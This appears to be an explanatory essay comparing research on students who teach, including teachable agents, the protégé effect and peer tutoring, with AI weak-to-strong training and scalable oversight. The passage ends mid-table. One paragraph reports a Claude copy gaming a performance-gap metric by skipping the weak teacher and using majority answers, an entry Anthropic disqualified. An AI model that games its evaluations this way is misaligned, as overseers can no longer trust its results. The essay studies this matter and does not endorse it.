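# What research on students who teach can tell us about weak supervisors training stronger AI

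## What do the two bodies of research study, and who is supposed to gain?

Since the middle of the twentieth century, educational psychologists have studied what happens to students who teach other students. AI safety researchers work on the newer and seemingly similar problem of how people, or weaker AI models, can train and check a model more capable than they are.

### A pupil, a computer character and a fever

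An eighth-grade pupil reads a one-page text about how the body produces a fever. The pupil then opens a program called Betty's Brain and designs a cartoon character, which the pupil teaches by drawing a map. Boxes hold quantities such as "heat release" and "body temperature", and arrows show which quantity raises or lowers which. The pupil can then pick a question from a menu, such as what happens to body temperature if more blood flows to the skin. The program works out the character's answer by following the arrows from box to box, lighting them up along the way. If the pupil has drawn an arrow wrongly, the answer is wrong even though the program has followed the map correctly, and the pupil has to find the mistake, often by going back to the text.

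In *Teachable Agents and the Protégé Effect*, Chase, Chin and colleagues (2009) use the term "teachable agent" for a software character that a student instructs and that answers questions from what the student taught it. They found that pupils who believed they were teaching the character put more work into learning than pupils who used the same software to learn for themselves, a difference known as the protégé effect.

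Learning by teaching is a separate claim that preparing to teach, explaining, or answering questions improves the teacher's own understanding. Extra effort is one plausible cause of that improvement, but a pupil could read for twice as long and still understand no more. Popular accounts tend to merge greater effort with better understanding. *Vanderbilt professors find that students learn by tutoring virtual peers* (2010), a news item from the university where some of the researchers worked, uses "protégé effect" to mean working harder, reasoning better and understanding more.

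Researchers usually report such gains as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Before the fever study began, for example, the pupils who would teach had an average science grade of 78.2 and the others 78.5, with standard deviations of 8.5 and 6.5. The pooled standard deviation is about 7.6, so the 0.3-point difference is an effect size of 0.04, and the groups started about level. *Learning by Preparing‐to‐Teach and Teaching*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 28 studies of learning by teaching, reports effect sizes of 0.35 for students who only prepared to teach and 0.56 for students who prepared and then taught, both compared with students who simply studied. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, those would be gains of 3.5 and 5.6 points.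 These figures cover only the tutors, the people who teach, and don't measure how much the tutees, the people being taught, learned.

### A small model labelling data for a larger one

In the AI case, the teacher and the learner are both language models. A small model trains on chess puzzles with known solutions until it can predict the best first move some of the time. It then predicts the first move for each puzzle in a new set, and many of its predictions are wrong. A much larger model trains on those predictions as if they were correct. Researchers then test the larger model on puzzles whose solutions they know.

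Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran this procedure on chess, on language tasks and on predicting which chatbot answer people prefer, and the larger model nearly always outperformed the small one that had labelled its data. Weak-to-strong generalisation means that a strong model does better than the weak supervisor whose imperfect signal it trained on. The proposed reason is elicitation, meaning that training gets a model to use knowledge it already has. The large model has already trained on an enormous amount of text, including chess, and the small model's labels may do little more than indicate which task to perform.

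The small model stands in for people. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary of the same work for a general audience, describes humans as future "weak supervisors" of models that could write millions of lines of code too complicated for experts to follow. Researchers can't yet run that experiment with people and a model that far beyond them, so they use two models of unequal ability. Burns and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this substitution. Today's large models learned from text by people who could already do the tasks, so drawing out those abilities may be easier now than it will be for skills no human has shown.

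Researchers can use a supervisor's signal to train a model in more than one way, and later comparisons depend on which one they used. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both change the model itself. In fine-tuning, developers take a model that has finished its main training and train it further on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward outputs they want and penalise outputs they do not, often based on human ratings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats both as parts of post-training, the stage that adapts a general model to particular uses.

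In in-context learning, a user places examples or instructions in the prompt, and the model follows the pattern for that one exchange without itself being changed. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) calls this few-shot learning. A chain of thought is the written reasoning a model produces on the way to an answer. A supervisor can read it, and a weaker model can write one for a stronger model to learn from.

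Supervisors also differ in what they pass on. A label is a bare answer or verdict, such as a chess move. An explanation gives the reasoning behind an answer, and a critique comments on the strong model's own attempt. The original weak-to-strong experiments used labels, which convey little by classroom standards. A small chess model's move contains much less information than the pupil's fever map, which lays out a whole structure of causes.

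### Scalable oversight

Weak-to-strong training keeps the supervisor as it is and aims to produce a learner that outperforms it. Scalable oversight aims to improve the supervision itself, with methods that help people judge or guide AI work they could not reliably assess unaided, for instance by having one model criticise another's output or by splitting a hard problem into parts small enough for a person to check.

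The meaning of "scalable oversight" has changed over time. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), in 2016 it meant making good use of a limited amount of human oversight in training, and by 2022 it meant supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe it as techniques that may let less capable systems oversee more capable ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses it for the whole problem of aligning models smarter than people. In that last sense, weak-to-strong training is a branch of scalable oversight, but Burns and colleagues treat the two as different approaches. The narrower sense is more useful for a comparison with teaching because it separates helping the teacher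 from hoping that the learner will outgrow the teacher.

In practice, the supervisor can be another AI. Casper and Mindermann report that leading developers increasingly use AI internally to oversee AI, including for safety evaluations. They describe the lack of verification that these overseer models are aligned as a core gap in the research.

### How to score a learner that started with a bad teacher

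A raw test score says little about weak-to-strong training. If the larger model gets 70 per cent, that could be a triumph or a waste, depending on how good its supervisor was and how good it could have been. Burns and colleagues therefore measure three scores. The weak score is the supervisor's own. The trained score belongs to the strong model after training on the supervisor's labels. The ceiling is what the same strong model achieves after training on ground truth, that is, on answers known to be correct. From these they compute the performance gap recovered:

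performance gap recovered = (trained score − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score)

If a weak supervisor scores 60, a strong model trained on its labels scores 70, and the ceiling is 80, then training closed 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, and the result is 10/20 = 0.5. A strong model that matches its supervisor gets 0, one that reaches the ceiling gets 1, and one that scores below its supervisor gets a negative number.

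The fraction doesn't show how large the gap is. Scores of 60, 61 and 62 also give 0.5, though the gain is only one point. The ceiling can also be exceeded, because it is only the score achieved by one particular way of training on correct answers. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports a method that keeps only the weak labels that a second predictor rates as likely to be right. Strong models trained on these labels matched models trained on ground truth and sometimes beat them, so the fraction was 1 or slightly above. A more serious problem is that measuring the ceiling requires correct answers, and there are none for the tasks that motivate the research, which are the ones people cannot evaluate.

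A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that the weak model taught the strong one anything. Anthropic had nine copies of its Claude model try to raise the performance gap recovered for a pair of small open models. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in a week, and after five more days the Claude copies reached 0.97. The best method did not produce a statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. During the experiment, one copy noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it skipped the weak teacher and had the strong model pick that answer. Anthropic disqualified the entry, which would otherwise have received a high score.

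### Who teaches whom, and whose gain counts

Two questions sort the cases.

| | Is the teacher weaker or stronger than the learner? | Whose gain do researchers measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Protégé effect | Stronger: the agent has only the facts the pupil gives it | The teacher's (effort) |
| Ordinary peer tutoring | Usually stronger | Mostly the learner's |
| Weak-to-strong training | Weaker | The learner's |
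| Distillation from a strong teacher | Stronger | The learner's |

In peer tutoring, an older or more advanced student helps another. Vanderbilt University notes that most studies of it look at improvement in the tutees, which is partly why the benefit to tutors seemed to deserve its own name. The closest equivalent in AI is distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". Distillation is cheap, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that it cannot directly improve the best models, because it needs a better model to copy. Weak-to-strong training is for cases where no better model or person exists.

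Research on the protégé effect and research on weak-to-strong training differ in both what they study and who is supposed to gain. In the fever lesson, the teachable agent was there to help pupils learn, and it didn't need to become an expert on fever itself. By the second day, the maps of the lower-achieving pupils who taught an agent gave right answers to fewer than three in ten of the possible questions. Chase and colleagues still had good reason to call the lesson a success for those pupils, because their maps were about three times as accurate as those of comparable pupils working for themselves. Weak-to-strong training is meant to improve the learner, so an experiment that left the learner this inaccurate would be a failure.

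Conversely, the experiment that Burns and colleagues ran can succeed completely even though, by design, the teacher gains nothing. The teacher is a small model that finishes its own training before it labels anything. Writing labels does not change the model, so its score stays the same.

So evidence that teaching helps the teacher cannot show that a weak supervisor will produce a good strong model. Nor does evidence that strong models outgrow their supervisors show whether people learn anything by supervising them. The argument "students learn by teaching, therefore weak models can teach strong ones" switches from what the teacher gains to what the learner gains.

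The table also has no row in which the teacher is weaker than the student and the teacher's own gain is measured. A person who oversees a more capable AI is a weaker teacher of this kind, and might come to understand the work better by overseeing it.

### What could still connect them

Three links between the fields survive this objection, and each needs evidence of its own.

**Weak teachers may help strong learners.** Weak-to-strong training depends on this, and the relevant human studies are those that test the tutee when the tutor is the less able of the two. The idea is more plausible for some kinds of help than for others. For example, a student who could not write a proof may still notice where a better student skipped a step. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) applies the same idea to models by having a weak model comment on a stronger model's attempt. The comment only has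 to point the revision in a useful direction without misleading the stronger model, and the weak model never has to solve the task or judge the result.

**Teaching may improve the supervisor.** The classroom findings apply more directly to AI here, if the supervisor is a person. Someone who explains a judgement to a model and then sees what the model does with it might notice errors in that judgement, much as the pupil notices a wrong arrow. But the pupil could go back to a correct text, and a person overseeing work beyond human understanding may have no such reference. If the supervisor is itself a model, teaching can improve it only if someone then trains it on what it wrote or on how its student performed.

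**Students and strong models may have similar problems learning from a less able teacher.** A student may ignore good advice from a classmate with worse grades, or copy a confident classmate's mistake. A strong model can likewise override a weak supervisor that was right, or reproduce the errors in its labels. The causes could be quite different, though. Pride might explain why the student doesn't listen, while a model may depart from its labels because of patterns it learned in earlier training. If so, a remedy that changes how the tutor comes across to the student would have no obvious counterpart in fine-tuning.

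## What does teaching a peer or a computer agent do for the student who teaches?

Students who teach usually work harder and often learn somewhat more, but the two gains don't always occur together. Much of the evidence on effort comes from studies of teachable agents, such as the one in Betty's Brain, because researchers can change what a student believes about the on-screen character while keeping the rest of the lesson almost the same. In many of the better-controlled experiments on learning, university students prepare a short lesson and only some of them go on to teach it.

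### How Betty's Brain gets from a map to an answer

The program answers a question by following a chain of the pupil's arrows and combining the increases and decreases they show. Suppose one arrow shows that more blood flow to the skin increases heat release, and another shows that more heat release lowers body temperature. The program then answers that more blood flow to the skin lowers body temperature. If the pupil leaves out the second arrow, the program has no path from blood flow to body temperature.

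In the fever lesson, Chase and colleagues gave pupils the boxes for the map and left them to work out the arrows from the text. Pupils could test their map with a quiz that checked its answers against an expert's map, which they never saw. They could also enter an online gameshow, where a host asked what happens to one quantity when another rises or falls. The pupil bet up to 500 points on the agent's answer, which came from its map, so one wrong arrow could lose the bet.

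### Same software, two stories

The 62 eighth-graders in the fever lesson came from four classes taught by the same science teacher at a middle school in the San Francisco Bay Area. They used the software for two 50-minute lessons and took a paper test on the third day.

On the first day, the two groups differed only in what they were told. One group heard that they were drawing the map to teach the character. The other heard that the character represented them and that the map was a way to learn about fever. Both groups could quiz the map and ask it questions, and at the end of the lesson all the pupils tried the gameshow, answering for themselves. On the second day, the gameshow also differed. The characters answered for the pupils who had taught them, while the other pupils still answered for themselves.

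The pupils who taught spent a larger share of both lessons on reading and map work, though they could have chatted online or played instead.

| | Taught an agent | Learned for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Map edits, day 1 | 16.7 | 13.8 |
| Map edits, day 2 | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| Map edits, daily average | 12.7 | 8.1 |
| Quizzes taken, daily average | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Lower achievers' map score, day 1 | 18.3% | 9.5% |
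| Lower achievers' map score, day 2 | 28.5% | 9.9% |

More of the difference in map edits comes from the second day, when only pupils with an agent needed a good map to win. Reading times are better evidence that the belief itself mattered. Pupils who taught read the fever text for nearly twice as long as the other pupils, and the gap was widest on the first day, before they knew that their agents would compete. Reading also took them away from the agent, so the fun of playing with it can't easily explain the extra time.

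The map score is the percentage of questions that can be answered correctly from a map, counting only questions about two quantities with a causal path between them. Among lower achievers, whose earlier science marks were in the bottom half, those learning for themselves barely improved their maps between the two days. Those with an agent kept editing, and their rising scores suggest that they were thinking about the arrows rather than changing them by trial and error.

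The paper test had questions at three levels. Pupils had to recall a fact from the text, such as why a fever can be good for you, combine facts to explain something, such as why shivering alone doesn't cause a fever, or apply facts to a new case, such as why a dry nose might mean that a dog has a fever. The advantage of having taught grew with the difficulty of the question. On the application questions, lower achievers who had taught an agent did about as well as higher achievers who had not. Chase and colleagues report the growing advantage as an interaction between group and type of question, which is a weaker result than a higher score across the whole test.

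The results also call for some caution because pupils were not assigned to groups individually. In two classes, half the pupils taught agents, and in the other two, half learned for themselves. The groups had nearly equal science marks beforehand, but habits such as chatting could have spread within a half-class. The statistical tests treated each pupil as an independent case, which probably makes the differences look more certain than they are.

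### What children said when an answer was wrong

Chase and colleagues looked for the reasons behind the extra effort in a second study, with 24 fifth-graders from a high-performing private school. Each child worked one-on-one with a researcher for about an hour, read the fever text, built a map and thought aloud through six gameshow questions. The researchers said a harder round was coming and let the child prepare with no time limit.

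Every child with an agent wanted to revise, compared with 64 per cent of the children playing for themselves. Among those who revised, the children with agents spent an average of 8.6 minutes on it and the others spent 2.5. Six in ten of the children with agents said something unhappy after a wrong answer ("Poor Diokiki… I'm sorry, Diokiki"), compared with 7 per cent of the others. After right answers, the two groups made similar remarks.

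The children knew that the agent was a program, but they talked as if it had a mind. About a fifth of their remarks about knowing or thinking attributed the thought or knowledge to the agent alone ("He totally knows this one"), and another quarter mixed the agent up with the child. Chase and colleagues propose three causes of the protégé effect based on remarks like these.

Children work for the agent because they feel responsible for teaching it well. One child said, "Whoa, I really need to teach him more." This feeling could also explain why pupils in the fever lesson put in extra time before they got any feedback.

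Teaching a computer agent can help a student see knowledge as something that can be revised. The psychologist Carol Dweck finds that people who think intelligence can grow persist longer when work is hard than people who think it is fixed. A child who doubts that they can get cleverer can still see exactly how to improve an agent, by correcting an arrow in its concept map.

**Teaching an agent can protect the child's ego.** If the agent fails, the child can put some of the blame on the agent or on poor teaching, which is easier to admit than poor ability. Children who can bear to look at a mistake are better able to fix it.

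The counts of who blamed whom complicate the last of these. Children with agents blamed themselves 0.54 times per wrong answer, not much less than the 0.65 times for children without agents. Children with agents also blamed the agent 0.47 times per wrong answer, and themselves and the agent together 0.66 times. So if the agent protected the children's egos, it did so by giving them something else to blame as well, while they still admitted their own part.

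None of this evidence directly tests the causes. A child who teaches an agent can talk about the agent as well as themselves, so they would probably make more remarks about blame even if blame had nothing to do with effort. Chase and colleagues suggest a comparison with students who build the same map but think of it as writing a computer program. If feeling responsible for a pupil makes students work harder, those who think they are programming should work less hard than those who think they are teaching.

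The extra effort did not improve the children's test scores. On a scale from 0 to 2 per question, the children with agents averaged 0.85 and those who worked for themselves 0.95, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small group. The setup favoured the children with agents, because the researchers had switched off the program's reasoning for the others, who therefore could not query their maps. Chase and colleagues had not expected a difference after a single hour with a text meant for pupils three years older, but the study is still a clear case of a protégé effect with no sign of learning by teaching.

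### Does the effort turn into knowledge?

A Swedish trial with a different agent also found no link between the two. In *Perceived Intelligence and Protégée Effect in a Techable Agent Software*, by Månsson, Haake and Gulz of Lund University, 94 fifth- and sixth-graders taught history to a "time elf" called Timy. The researchers randomly gave each pupil one of two versions. In the simpler one, each new lesson overwrote what Timy had learned before. In the other, Timy's certainty about a fact could rise or fall with further lessons, and Timy occasionally asked the pupil to confirm a fact.

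Pupils did not rate the more sophisticated Timy as significantly more intelligent. But among the 85 pupils with complete data, those who thought Timy was more intelligent also tended to report a stronger protégé effect, with a correlation of 0.64 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The protégé effect did not correlate significantly with scores on a ten-question history test.

This is limited evidence against learning by teaching. Every pupil in the trial taught Timy, so it couldn't show whether teaching beats ordinary study. Månsson and colleagues also measured the protégé effect with five questionnaire items, whereas Chase and colleagues counted minutes and map edits. A pupil who enjoyed the game might rate both Timy's intelligence and their own effort highly, a possibility Månsson and colleagues raise. In *Teaching without learning*, a shorter account of the trial, Månsson and Haake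 conclude that designers of teachable agents needn't concentrate only on how well the agent learns. That limited conclusion seems right, since the better algorithm made no detectable difference to how pupils saw Timy.

A later experiment from the same university did compare teaching with not teaching, by measuring performance. Ternblad, Haake and Tärning (2022), in *I will help you, but will you help me?*, analysed 156 sixth-graders who played a Timy game over three lessons. Some pupils had to gather facts and teach them to Timy, who was ill with time-travel sickness. For the others, Timy only introduced the story and the tasks. Pupils counted as performing well if they completed at least three of the six tasks and got at least half of a six-question test right.

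In Ternblad and colleagues' statistical model, lower achievers had about a 35 per cent probability of performing well when they played for themselves and 72 per cent when they taught Timy. For higher achievers, the probability was 92 per cent when they played for themselves and 84 per cent when they taught, a drop that could be due to chance. Lower achievers also gained most in the fever lesson. The pattern in the Timy study is slightly less clear because the researchers sorted middling readers into the higher or lower group by their performance on the first task, which pupils had already played in one version or the other.

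They also asked how far pupils agreed that Timy needed their help. Among pupils who taught, this rating was the only significant predictor of performing well, for both higher and lower achievers. The predicted chance of performing well rises from about 41 per cent at the lowest rating to about 91 per cent at the highest. But pupils gave the rating after the game, so those who had done well might have credited their own help, and those who had done badly might have preferred to think that Timy hadn't needed any. Ternblad and colleagues mention both possibilities, and the second resembles the ego protection that Chase and colleagues describe.

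Longer use of teachable agents gives more encouraging results. Chase and colleagues describe a two-month study by Wagster and colleagues in which fifth-graders drew maps of river ecology. Some taught Betty, while others worked with an on-screen mentor, Mr Davis, who traced through their maps exactly as Betty did. The children who taught drew more accurate maps, and did so again in a later unit on land ecology, after the comparison had ended. *Preparing Students for Future Learning with Teachable Agents* (Chin, Dohmen and colleagues, 2010) reports two classroom studies in which children who had used the agents were better prepared to learn new science from their ordinary lessons, even after they stopped using the software. If effort helps by building better habits of reasoning about causes, an hour may be too short for the benefit to show.

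### Expecting to teach and then doing it

Teaching a classmate or a computer agent combines several activities. The tutor studies the material knowing that somebody will depend on it, explains it, and then responds to questions. *Learning by Teaching* (Fiorella, 2023) reviews experiments that separate these activities, following a division that the psychologists Bargh and Schul proposed in 1980.

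In some experiments, students expect to teach but never do. Nestojko and colleagues asked university students to study texts either for a test or in order to teach, then tested them all. Fiorella reports that those who had expected to teach remembered more, organised it better and did better on questions about the main ideas. The effect isn't reliable. Renkl found no benefit when students prepared to teach worked examples in probability, probably because the prospect of teaching made them anxious. Fukaya found a benefit only among students who thought a good explanation connects new material to what one already knows, and none among those who thought of it as a summary.

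Fiorella and his supervisor, Richard Mayer, ran four experiments to find out whether teaching helps students more than just expecting to teach. Students studied a paper lesson on the Doppler effect, the change in pitch as a source of sound moves towards or away from a listener. They expected either to take a test or to teach, and some then recorded a video lecture. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning by Teaching and Teaching Expectancy* (Fiorella, 2013) reports that the advantage depended on when students were tested. On an immediate test, students who had prepared to teach outscored those who had prepared for a test, with effect sizes of 0.59 and 0.55, and giving the lecture added nothing. A week later, preparing to teach no longer helped on its own, but students who had actually taught outscored those who had only prepared, with effect sizes of 0.79 in one experiment and 0.90 in another.

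*Role of expectations and explanations in learning by teaching* (Fiorella and Mayer, 2014) reports the same pattern, with an effect size of 0.55 on an immediate test for expecting to teach and 0.56 on a delayed test for actually teaching. The two works share a lesson and one figure, so they may partly report the same experiments and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Fiorella's later review cites an experiment by Guerrero and Wiley in which the benefit of merely expecting to teach did last.

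Kobayashi (2024) is a meta-analysis of 39 studies of students who taught after studying. It separates those who knew beforehand that they would teach from those who did not. The table shows its results beside the two averages from the earlier meta-analysis of 28 studies.

| What students did | Compared with | Effect size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to teach, but only studied | Ordinary study | 0.35 | *Learning by Preparing‐to‐Teach and Teaching* |
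| Expected to teach, then taught | Ordinary study | 0.56 | *Learning by Preparing‐to‐Teach and Teaching* |
| Expected to teach, then taught | Ordinary study | 0.48 | Kobayashi |
| Taught without having expected to | Ordinary study | −0.02 | Kobayashi |
| Expected to teach, then taught | Expecting to teach, but only studying | 0.38 | Kobayashi |

Surprisingly, the effect was −0.02 for students who explained material they had studied without expecting to teach it. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.14 to 0.11, so any average gain is small. Students who knew in advance that they would teach did better than students who only prepared, so they gained from the teaching as well as the preparation. Kobayashi interprets this to mean that preparing to teach makes the explaining useful. The comparison is between different studies, which could differ in other ways, but it held up when Kobayashi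 allowed for two likely differences, the quality of the comparison group's study method and whether the teaching was in writing.

Advance warning may also explain why experiments disagree about whether having an audience helps. In some, students learned more by explaining to another person than to themselves, while in others they learned no more, or even less. Fiorella points out that in the second group, nobody had told the students before they studied that they would be explaining to others.

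### Is it only practice at remembering?

Explaining without notes may help students learn simply because it makes them recall the material. Psychologists have long known that recalling something fixes it in memory better than rereading it. If recall accounts for the whole benefit, students would learn as much by writing down everything they remember, without teaching anyone.

Koh, Lee and Lim tested this idea in *The learning benefits of teaching*. Jarrett (2018) describes the experiment in *Learning by teaching others is extremely effective*. The 124 students knew nothing about the Doppler effect and studied a text on it for ten minutes, all expecting to teach it. For the next five minutes, some gave a filmed lesson without notes, some delivered a lesson word for word from a script, some wrote down all they could remember, and the rest did arithmetic. A week later, everyone took a surprise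 test that asked them to explain the main concepts.

Students who taught without notes outscored those who read the script by 0.57 standard deviations and those who did arithmetic by 0.82. But students who only wrote down what they remembered did just as well, outscoring the same two groups by 0.65 and 0.91. Koh and colleagues concluded that the benefit of teaching comes from recall.

Kobayashi (2022), in *The Retrieval Practice Hypothesis in Research on Learning by Teaching*, finds this premature. Someone who reads out a script doesn't have to recall the material or compose an explanation, so we can't tell which omission accounts for the script group's results. Other experiments comparing explaining with recall have had mixed results. Several found no significant difference, with effect sizes between −0.47 and 0.28, while others found an advantage for explaining of 0.36 to 1.10. Jarrett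 adds that everyone in the experiment had expected to teach, which may partly explain why the students who only recalled the text did so well. Given Kobayashi's later result on advance warning, this objection looks stronger now than in 2018.

The recall account also doesn't easily explain why students tend to benefit from explaining aloud, such as on video, but often not from explaining in writing, since practising recall seems to work equally well in either form. In one experiment that Fiorella cites, students learned more from writing an explanation for themselves than from writing one for others. In another, students typed their explanations into a chat box, which was meant to make the reader feel more present, but this didn't help. One suggestion is that speakers feel they have an audience. They say "I" and "you" more often than writers do, and Jacob and colleagues found that students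 who addressed their audience more in this way learned more from difficult texts. Recall probably explains much of the benefit of teaching, but not all of it.

### Tutors who recite

In *Understanding Tutor Learning*, Roscoe and Chi review five meta-analyses of peer tutoring outside the laboratory. They put the average effect size for tutors' learning at about 0.35 and call such effects "underwhelming". The gains vary widely. In one meta-analysis, the effect size was 0.62 in mathematics and 0.21 in reading. It was 0.56 for programmes shorter than a month but only 0.10 for those longer than five months, perhaps because tutors benefit early and other students then catch up. In another meta-analysis, it was 0.94 for programmes that gave students more control over their goals and choices, and 0.30 for those that gave them less.

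Roscoe and Chi think that how much tutors learn depends largely on what they do while teaching. In knowledge-telling, the tutor recites or summarises the book. In knowledge-building, the tutor checks whether the material makes sense, connects it to other things and works out what the book leaves unsaid. One of their experiments used a text about the eye. A tutor who repeats that horizontal cells connect receptors to other receptors is knowledge-telling. A tutor who explains how somebody could be blind to just one or two colours has to combine several facts about receptors, and may realise they don't know one of them.

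Roscoe and Chi's *Tutor learning* (2008) reports that tutors in that experiment mostly just told tutees what they already knew. They learned most when they built on that knowledge, which they did mostly in response to the tutee. Questions that contained an inference, or needed one for an answer, led tutors to explain more fully and check their own understanding more. In *The Influence of the Tutee in Learning by Peer Tutoring*, Roscoe and Chi found a similar pattern in their recordings. Tutors raised most of the topics, but tutees prompted the thorough discussion of them. A tutor's own learning may therefore depend on having a tutee who asks good questions, however much the tutee learns. The meta-analysis of 28 studies is consistent with this. Students gained more from preparing and giving a lesson with an exchange of questions than from preparing and giving a lecture. Even expecting such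 an exchange led to larger gains.

Tutors who recite may still notice what they don't understand. In *Self-monitoring and knowledge-building in learning by teaching* (2014), tutors often monitored their own comprehension, but many went on reciting anyway. They had more trouble acting on a gap than noticing it. A human tutee who nods along doesn't help the tutor act, but Betty's Brain does, because the pupil can trace the agent's wrong answer to particular arrows and change them.

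Training can shift tutors towards knowledge-building, but its content matters more than its amount. Roscoe and Chi found little difference on average between trained and untrained tutors, but large gains when the training taught tutors to build on what they and their tutees already knew. Drawing while explaining also helps. In an experiment by Fiorella and Kuhlmann, students who drew while they explained the respiratory system to a camera went beyond the text more often, and a week later they scored higher than students who had only explained or only drawn.

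### If the agent were a language model

Unlike a language model, Betty and Timy know only what the pupil has taught them, and this matters for nearly every result above. A language model has already learned from large amounts of text and might explain fever well however badly the pupil taught it. The pupil would then lose the main benefit of Betty's Brain, an agent whose mistakes are the pupil's own. Pupils might also find it hard to believe that such an agent needs their help, and in the Swedish experiment the pupils who doubted this did worse. A developer would have to keep the model from using what it already knows and convince pupils that it needs their help.

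On the other hand, a language model can hold a conversation, which Betty's question menu doesn't allow. It could ask why shivering isn't enough to cause a fever, and reject an answer copied from the text. Questions like that got Roscoe and Chi's tutors to stop reciting. Pupils would probably have to speak their answers, because students seem to gain little from typing explanations for others.

Long conversations and enthusiastic ratings would show only that pupils were engaged. To show learning by teaching, researchers would need to test the pupils later, without the agent, and compare them with classmates who had used the same model for ordinary study. Otherwise, any gain could come from what the model told the pupils rather than from their teaching.

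## Can a less able peer teach a more able learner?

People can learn from talking to somebody who knows no more than they do. There is much less evidence about learners who are clearly ahead of the person helping them, and in one experiment with children, the more able ones got worse. In weak-to-strong training, the weak supervisor is in the helper's position, so the relevant human results are those for the person being helped.

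A less able helper might know something the learner doesn't, even though they know less overall. They might also help without being right, by prompting the learner to think the problem through again or by disagreeing in a way that exposes a mistake.

### Peer tutors usually know more than their tutees

The classic figures on peer tutoring come from Cohen, Kulik and Kulik (1982), who pooled 65 studies of programmes in which schoolchildren tutored other schoolchildren. *Cross-Age Tutoring*, a later review, gives the tutees' effect sizes as 0.29 for reading and 0.60 for mathematics. The mathematics estimate is less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.91.

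These averages can't show whether weak tutors help strong tutees, because the tutor is usually more able. In cross-age tutoring, for example, an older pupil teaches a younger one. Reciprocal tutoring looks like a better source of evidence, since classmates take turns and the weaker one must sometimes teach the stronger. But *Preliminary Empirical Model of Crucial Determinants of Best Practice for Peer Tutoring*, a more recent meta-analysis, criticises earlier ones for not comparing these arrangements or considering how advanced the tutor and tutee were. It also says they didn't deal properly with publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, which would make the averages too high.

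Even with a good comparison, if a strong pupil's marks went up after reciprocal tutoring, we wouldn't know whether the weaker classmate's lessons had helped. The strong pupil also spends half the time as the tutor, and tutors learn from teaching.

### What beginners explain better than experts

Knowing more doesn't always make someone a better teacher. In *Bothered by abstraction* (Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer, 2001), experts and beginners gave novices instructions for wiring an electronic circuit. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements than the beginners, and fewer concrete ones.

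In a second study, novices taught by beginners did better than novices taught by experts on the task they had been taught, but worse on a different task in the same field. This is probably because beginners gave more concrete instructions, such as which wire goes to which terminal, which are easy to follow but apply to only one circuit. An explanation of how current flows is harder to use at first but also applies to other circuits.

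Experts also find it hard to imagine not knowing what they know, a problem often called the expert's blind spot. Singh (2016), in *Impact of peer interaction on conceptual test performance*, suggests that long experience can make an idea so obvious to instructors that they don't see why students misread it. A beginner in mechanics may have to keep displacement, velocity and acceleration in mind as three separate things, but an expert treats them as one. When explaining a problem, the expert may therefore unknowingly skip the step that connects them.

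Advocates of near-peer teaching, in which the teacher is only a little ahead of the learner, argue that such a teacher remembers learning the same material. Singh similarly argues that classmates can often relate to each other's difficulties better than an instructor can, because they have recently struggled with the same material. That is plausible, but Singh's experiment didn't compare classmates' explanations with an instructor's. The wiring experiment compared two levels of teacher, and its results support the near-peer claim for the task being taught but not for new tasks.

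The beginners in that experiment still knew more about the circuit than the novices did, so they passed on new information in a form the novices could use. A teacher who knows less than the learner doesn't have this advantage, because the steps a beginner remembers to explain are ones a more advanced learner has probably already mastered.

### Right answers from groups that had none

In peer instruction, a method that the physicist Eric Mazur popularised, students answer a question alone, discuss it with their neighbours and answer again. More of them usually get it right the second time. They might have understood something new or just copied a neighbour who knew the answer.

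Smith and colleagues (2009) tried to find out whether students who discuss a question come to understand it or only copy a peer's answer. They studied 350 students on an introductory genetics course at the University of Colorado Boulder. Scheffer's *A Summary and Commentary on Smith et al* describes how the students voted with clickers before and after discussing a question. Each student then worked alone on a new question that tested the same concept in a different context. A student who had only copied an answer should have struggled with the new question, but 77 per cent of those who had switched from a wrong answer to a right one got it right.

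Of the students who were wrong both before and after the discussion, 44 per cent got the new question right. With four answers to choose from, guessing would give about 25 per cent. Some groups reached the right answer when no member had started with it, which suggests that discussion can help even if nobody knows the answer. However, all the students took part in discussions, so some of the improvement could have come from spending longer on the concept.

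Singh gave 148 students in an introductory physics course a test on electricity and magnetism, with 32 questions and five possible answers to each. They worked alone for 50 minutes, handed in their answers, and then took the same test again with a partner they had chosen, without being told which answers were right. When neither partner had been right alone, the pair got the question right 29 per cent of the time.

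The pairs were probably not guessing. When both partners had chosen the same wrong answer, three of the four remaining answers were also wrong, so guessing among them would have led to another wrong answer three times as often as to the right one. Instead, 25 per cent of these pairs moved to the right answer and only 8 per cent to another wrong one. Seeing the questions a second time doesn't explain much either, since pairs who had not first taken the test alone scored 71 per cent, close to the 74 per cent of those who had.

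The pairs who began with the same wrong answer are the best evidence that a partner can help by getting someone to reason again, because neither had the right answer to pass on and they had no disagreement to settle. Students told Singh that talking to a partner made them think harder about the concepts, find flaws in their first reasoning and remember ideas they couldn't recall alone.

Most of the improvement still came from one partner knowing the answer. Students averaged 56 per cent alone and 74 per cent in pairs. Singh's figures imply that about 11 of the 18 points gained came from questions one partner had already got right, and 7 from questions neither had.

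Later studies used the same two measures with more advanced students. In *How often does unguided peer interaction lead to correct response consensus?*, Ghimire and Singh (2025) gave the electricity and magnetism test to 42 physics graduate students, who then worked in 20 groups. *Using Unguided Peer Collaboration to Facilitate Early Educators' Pedagogical Development* (2025) reports results for physics teaching assistants on a magnetism test. The table shows how often groups agreed on the right answer.

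| Study | Learners | One member was right alone | No member was right alone |
|---|---|---|---|
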